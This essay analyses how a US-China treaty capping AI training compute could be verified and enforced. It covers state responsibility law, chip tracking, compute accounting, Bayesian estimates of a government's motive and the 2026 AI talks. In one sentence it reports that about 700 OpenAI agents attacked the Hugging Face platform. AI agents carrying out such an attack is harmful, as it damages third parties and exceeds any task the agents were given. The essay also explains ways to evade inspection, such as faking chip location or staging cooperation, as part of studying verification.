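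Article 4 also covers local governments. Under Article 7, officials still act for the state when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a city hid a private company's training run, China would be responsible for the concealment even if no minister knew about it.

A treaty can replace these general rules with stricter ones. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise those companies. The law of the sea sets a weaker rule for deep-sea mining. A mining company needs a government sponsor, and an international tribunal advised in 2011 that the sponsor must make serious efforts to keep the company within the rules. A sponsor that has done so is not responsible for the company's breach.

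The Outer Space Treaty's approach would suit a ceiling on AI training better than the deep-sea mining approach. China would be in breach if a training run exceeded the ceiling, whether the company wanted revenue, its founder was curious or the army had ordered it. Under the deep-sea mining approach, the other governments would have to prove that China had supervised the company poorly, and they could spend months arguing about what a city official should have noticed.

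Motive would still matter in deciding how to respond to a breach. Better inspectors may be what's needed if the government supervised a company badly, but a government that ordered the training run itself needs a reason to stop.

### What inspectors could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The ceiling is very low, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek's R1 model and a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export controls.

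To enforce such a ceiling, inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a violator can spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also work out roughly where a chip is by timing the signals it exchanges with servers around the world, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, but the remote method needs more secure chips.

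Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust. Inspectors then ask whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. Here is an example with invented numbers:

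1. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours.
3. In 30 days the data centre provides 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.
4. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of this time, 360,000 chip-hours remain, which is too little for a forbidden run.
5. After a second month like this, 720,000 unexplained chip-hours have built up, which is enough.

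Inspectors would have to add up the gaps over time and across sites, and lower the ceiling as developers learned to train with less computing power.

Some technical measures could reduce the amount of checking needed. A data centre could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they would be of little use in a large training run spread across many groups. A secure processor attached to each chip could also record its work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version within two years. They also say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for them.

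McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that an agreement with China today would be "impossible to verify". R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage by which old naval treaties limited warships, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is a good argument against limiting what a model can do or which ideas researchers may pursue, but a weaker one against limiting chip-hours, which inspectors can count much as they once counted tonnes. The remaining disagreement is largely about access to data centres. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement enough to open theirs, but McGuire does not expect China to want one that much.

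Even excellent access would reveal little about intent.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether chips are missing | Whether someone sold them for profit or diverted them to the army |
| Data-centre records and power use | How much computing is unexplained | Who wanted the work done |
| Logs of a training run | Its size, dates and location | Whether any official knew about it |
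| Interviews and reports from staff | Who gave the instructions, if the witness knows | What happened above the witness's level |

Accounts from staff are the only evidence in the table that could directly reveal a motive. An engineer might have heard a manager mention a request from a ministry. But most engineers would know only what the manager chose to tell them, and those who knew more might be afraid to speak. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a draft law by Chinese scholars that would require AI companies to have systems for whistleblowers and penalise retaliation with at least twelve months' wages. The draft has no official status, and it would do little to reassure someone who had told foreigners about a state project.

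### A worked example

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared training run at a private Chinese company. The company may have hidden it from Beijing, central officials may have known about it and tolerated it, or the state may have directed it. The other governments ask Beijing for the company's records and access to its staff.

The percentages in this example are invented. Before Beijing replies, analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that the company hid the run, a 30 per cent chance that officials tolerated it and a 20 per cent chance that the state directed it. They also estimate how likely Beijing would be to cooperate promptly in each case.

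| Explanation | Starting estimate | Chance of prompt cooperation | Estimate after cooperation | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from Beijing | 50% | 60% | 81% | 32% |
| Tolerated | 30% | 20% | 16% | 38% |
| Directed by the state | 20% | 5% | 3% | 30% |

To update the estimates after cooperation, the analysts multiply each row's starting estimate by its chance of cooperation. This gives 30, 6 and 1 per cent, or 37 per cent in total. The company's share is 30 ÷ 37, or about 81 per cent. After a refusal, they use the chances of refusal instead, which are 40, 80 and 95 per cent.

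Analysts learn much more from a state's cooperation than from its refusal. A state is twelve times as likely to cooperate when the company hid the run as when the state directed it, because a state would rarely open the records of its own secret project. A guilty state is only about 2.4 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. A refusal leaves the analysts slightly less certain than they were at the start, since no explanation then has a probability as high as 40 per cent.

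A government that is keeping to the limit might still refuse to hand over records. They may contain military or commercial secrets unrelated to the run, and Chinese law restricts giving data to foreign authorities. Officials may also be unable to agree on an answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that China's foreign ministry, which would probably receive the request, cannot give orders to the planning agency, the internet regulator, the police or the armed forces. Chinese delegates at first dismissed the evidence on CFC-11, although the central government had no apparent reason to protect the factories.

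Once Beijing knew that other governments reasoned this way, it could stage cooperation, for example by handing over edited logs, producing rehearsed witnesses and blaming a manager. If a state that had tolerated or directed the run would do this half the time, and a state that had done neither would cooperate 60 per cent of the time, the estimates for the three cases after cooperation are 55 per cent for neither, 27 per cent for tolerated and 18 per cent for directed. These are almost the same as at the start.

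Inspectors can make staging harder by choosing which records to copy, which staff to interview and which of the company's other sites to visit. The treaty should set a deadline for granting access, so that both sides know what counts as a refusal, but it should not list in advance what inspectors will ask for. A state could prepare one false set of logs fairly easily, but it would be much harder to make them agree with the electricity bills, the chip maker's delivery records and the accounts of randomly chosen engineers.

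Other evidence can help after a refusal. Suppose inspectors learn that the company started selling access to the model within a month. They put the chance of this at 70 per cent if the company had hidden the run, 50 per cent if officials had tolerated it and 10 per cent if the state had directed it, since a secret military model would normally stay off the market. The probabilities of the three explanations then move from 32, 38 and 30 per cent to about 50, 43 and 7 per cent. State direction now looks unlikely even though Beijing refused to help, but the inspectors still cannot tell whether officials knew.

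Analysts would disagree about every number. The method is useful mainly because they must write down what they expect in each case before Beijing replies, which makes it harder to treat any reply as proof of what they already believed.

### Matching the response to the finding

Whatever the developer's motive, the training run has to stop, the company has to preserve its records, and inspectors need to secure the trained model before anyone copies it. Governments can ask for all of this on the first day, but later steps depend on what they find.

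- **The company hid the run.** Beijing should penalise the company, and the other governments should check that it does. A fine is easy to refund in secret, so it is better to take away something outsiders can observe, such as imported chips, a licence for large training runs or access to foreign customers.
- **Officials tolerated it.** Punishing only the company would leave the officials free to do the same again. The other governments could demand the names of those responsible, permanent inspectors at large data centres and a date by which both must happen.
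- **The state directed it.** Other governments could suspend some of their own obligations, stop chip sales or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans, and would allow governments to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

International law limits some of these responses. If a government responds to a Chinese breach by breaking one of its own obligations to China, the Articles on State Responsibility require the response to be proportionate, aimed at bringing China back into compliance and reversible as far as possible. If one party to a two-country treaty seriously breaches it, the other can suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more members, the others generally have to agree unanimously to do this, although a member particularly affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

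After a refusal, governments will often have to act on estimates like those while all three explanations are still plausible. They would do better to pause chip deliveries and demand access by a fixed date, with suspension to follow if Beijing missed it, than to leave the treaty immediately or do nothing. Leaving immediately would carry a 70 per cent chance of abandoning the treaty over a run the state did not direct, while doing nothing would carry a 30 per cent chance of letting a state project continue. Governments can resume the deliveries if the company turns out to have acted alone, but an abandoned treaty would be much harder to restore.

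### Should Washington sign anything?

American analysts disagreed in 2026 about whether the United States should seek a limit. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, wrote before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May that he expected China to use any talks to get better technology. At the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire recommended "maximum pressure", meaning export controls tight enough to lengthen the American lead from eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four. He thought China would then want limits on American AI and would comply with an agreement for fear that better American models would detect cheating.

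This plan depends on future American models finding breaches that inspectors cannot find today, and nobody has shown that they could. A country two years behind might also have a strong reason to cheat, even if it badly wanted an agreement. But McGuire is probably right that Beijing would give up little while it believes it can catch up.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes talks without bargaining. Experts would exchange methods for testing models and preventing their use in cyberattacks or weapons, and each government would then do what it thought sensible. The paper's example is the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each side made because it already wanted to follow that policy. Verification is less important for such promises, since neither side gains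 much by breaking them. But this approach would not produce a limit on training, because a limit matters only if it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise have done.

R Street, a free-market think tank, supports talks and crisis hotlines but opposes any binding limit. It cites two failed treaties. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly broke it. Both dangers are real, but the biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so it is a poor test of a treaty with them. Japan had to give two years' notice, which at least warned the other navies. An AI agreement could require notice too, though two years is a long time in AI development.

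The Asia Society focuses more on who would carry out an agreement than on whether to sign one. It finds that the people who can test advanced models have little authority in either country, and that the officials in charge lack the ability to test them. It expects the talks to take at least one or two years and to produce several connected channels for technical exchanges, political oversight and small confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological weapons. This is the most practical of the four positions for judging compliance. If no Chinese office can both understand a training log and order a company to produce it, other governments will get slow answers even when Beijing is honest, and will struggle to tell slow answers from refusals.

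### What the 2026 talks settled

The two governments agreed in May to talk about AI and began to structure the talks in September. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of trade consultations. R Street had already objected to the Treasury leading on AI because the department has no expertise in the technology.

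Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

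The published terms give very little detail. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's report used "artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said three days after the visit ended that China wanted to keep talking to Washington but also wanted the United Nations to have the central role.

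If inspectors found an undeclared training run, a channel for incidents would help the United States and China reach each other, provided that both had appointed contacts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures could help establish early in a crisis what had happened. In a discouraging precedent, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Another researcher noted that the plan left out the AI companies, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident.

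Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Three days before the meeting, Washington had moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

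The most specific result came from a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the start of a large attack. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

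Nothing made public in September or November restricts what a company may train or lets anyone inspect a data centre, so there is no AI limit yet for China to keep or break. The military understanding would also be extremely hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a human to approve its target looks the same from outside as one that does not. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

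### How American compliance would look from Beijing

Chinese officials would face the same problems if inspectors found an undeclared training run at an American company. Under the general rules of state responsibility, the run would not count as an act of the US government unless the government had directed or controlled it. If the treaty used wording like that of the Outer Space Treaty, the run would be an American breach whatever the motive.

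Inspectors would have a larger job in the United States because American companies have far more chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as US firms. If inspectors could not account for 2 per cent of the American total, the missing amount would be about as large as China's entire production.

Chinese officials might also find it hard to believe that Washington had not known about a company's hidden run. Since April 2024, US government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and the test for which models qualify is secret. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a company could still hide a run. But the Asia Society warns that such close cooperation may reinforce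 Beijing's belief that American laboratories are becoming part of the security state. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June would also make it harder for Washington to claim that it could not act quickly.

American companies can have mixed motives too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for slowing AI development to improve safety and also said a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A Chinese analyst could read the essay as sincere concern about safety, a defence of Anthropic's market position or support for US strategy, and find some evidence for each.

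Chinese officials would have one advantage because American misconduct is more likely to become public. Outside investigators, for example, have described how about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A company can go to court to keep its records private, so its lawyers, rather than the White House, may be causing a delay. But a classified project would be much better hidden, and the government's public signals have not been reassuring. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its model evaluations. In September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

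Testing each other's models would also be a problem, because if US officials asked to examine an unreleased DeepSeek model, China could ask for Mythos, which Anthropic has already refused to share with a Chinese think tank. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests inside protected hardware that reveals the results but not the model, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

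Chinese officials' interpretation of an American refusal would depend heavily on what they already believed. Suppose they started from a 20 per cent chance that the company had hidden the run from Washington, a 30 per cent chance that officials had tolerated it and a 50 per cent chance that the state had directed it. With the same invented chances of cooperation as before, their estimate that the state had directed the run would fall to 12 per cent if Washington helped promptly and rise to 60 per cent if it refused. The latter is twice the figure that American analysts reached about China after an identical refusal.
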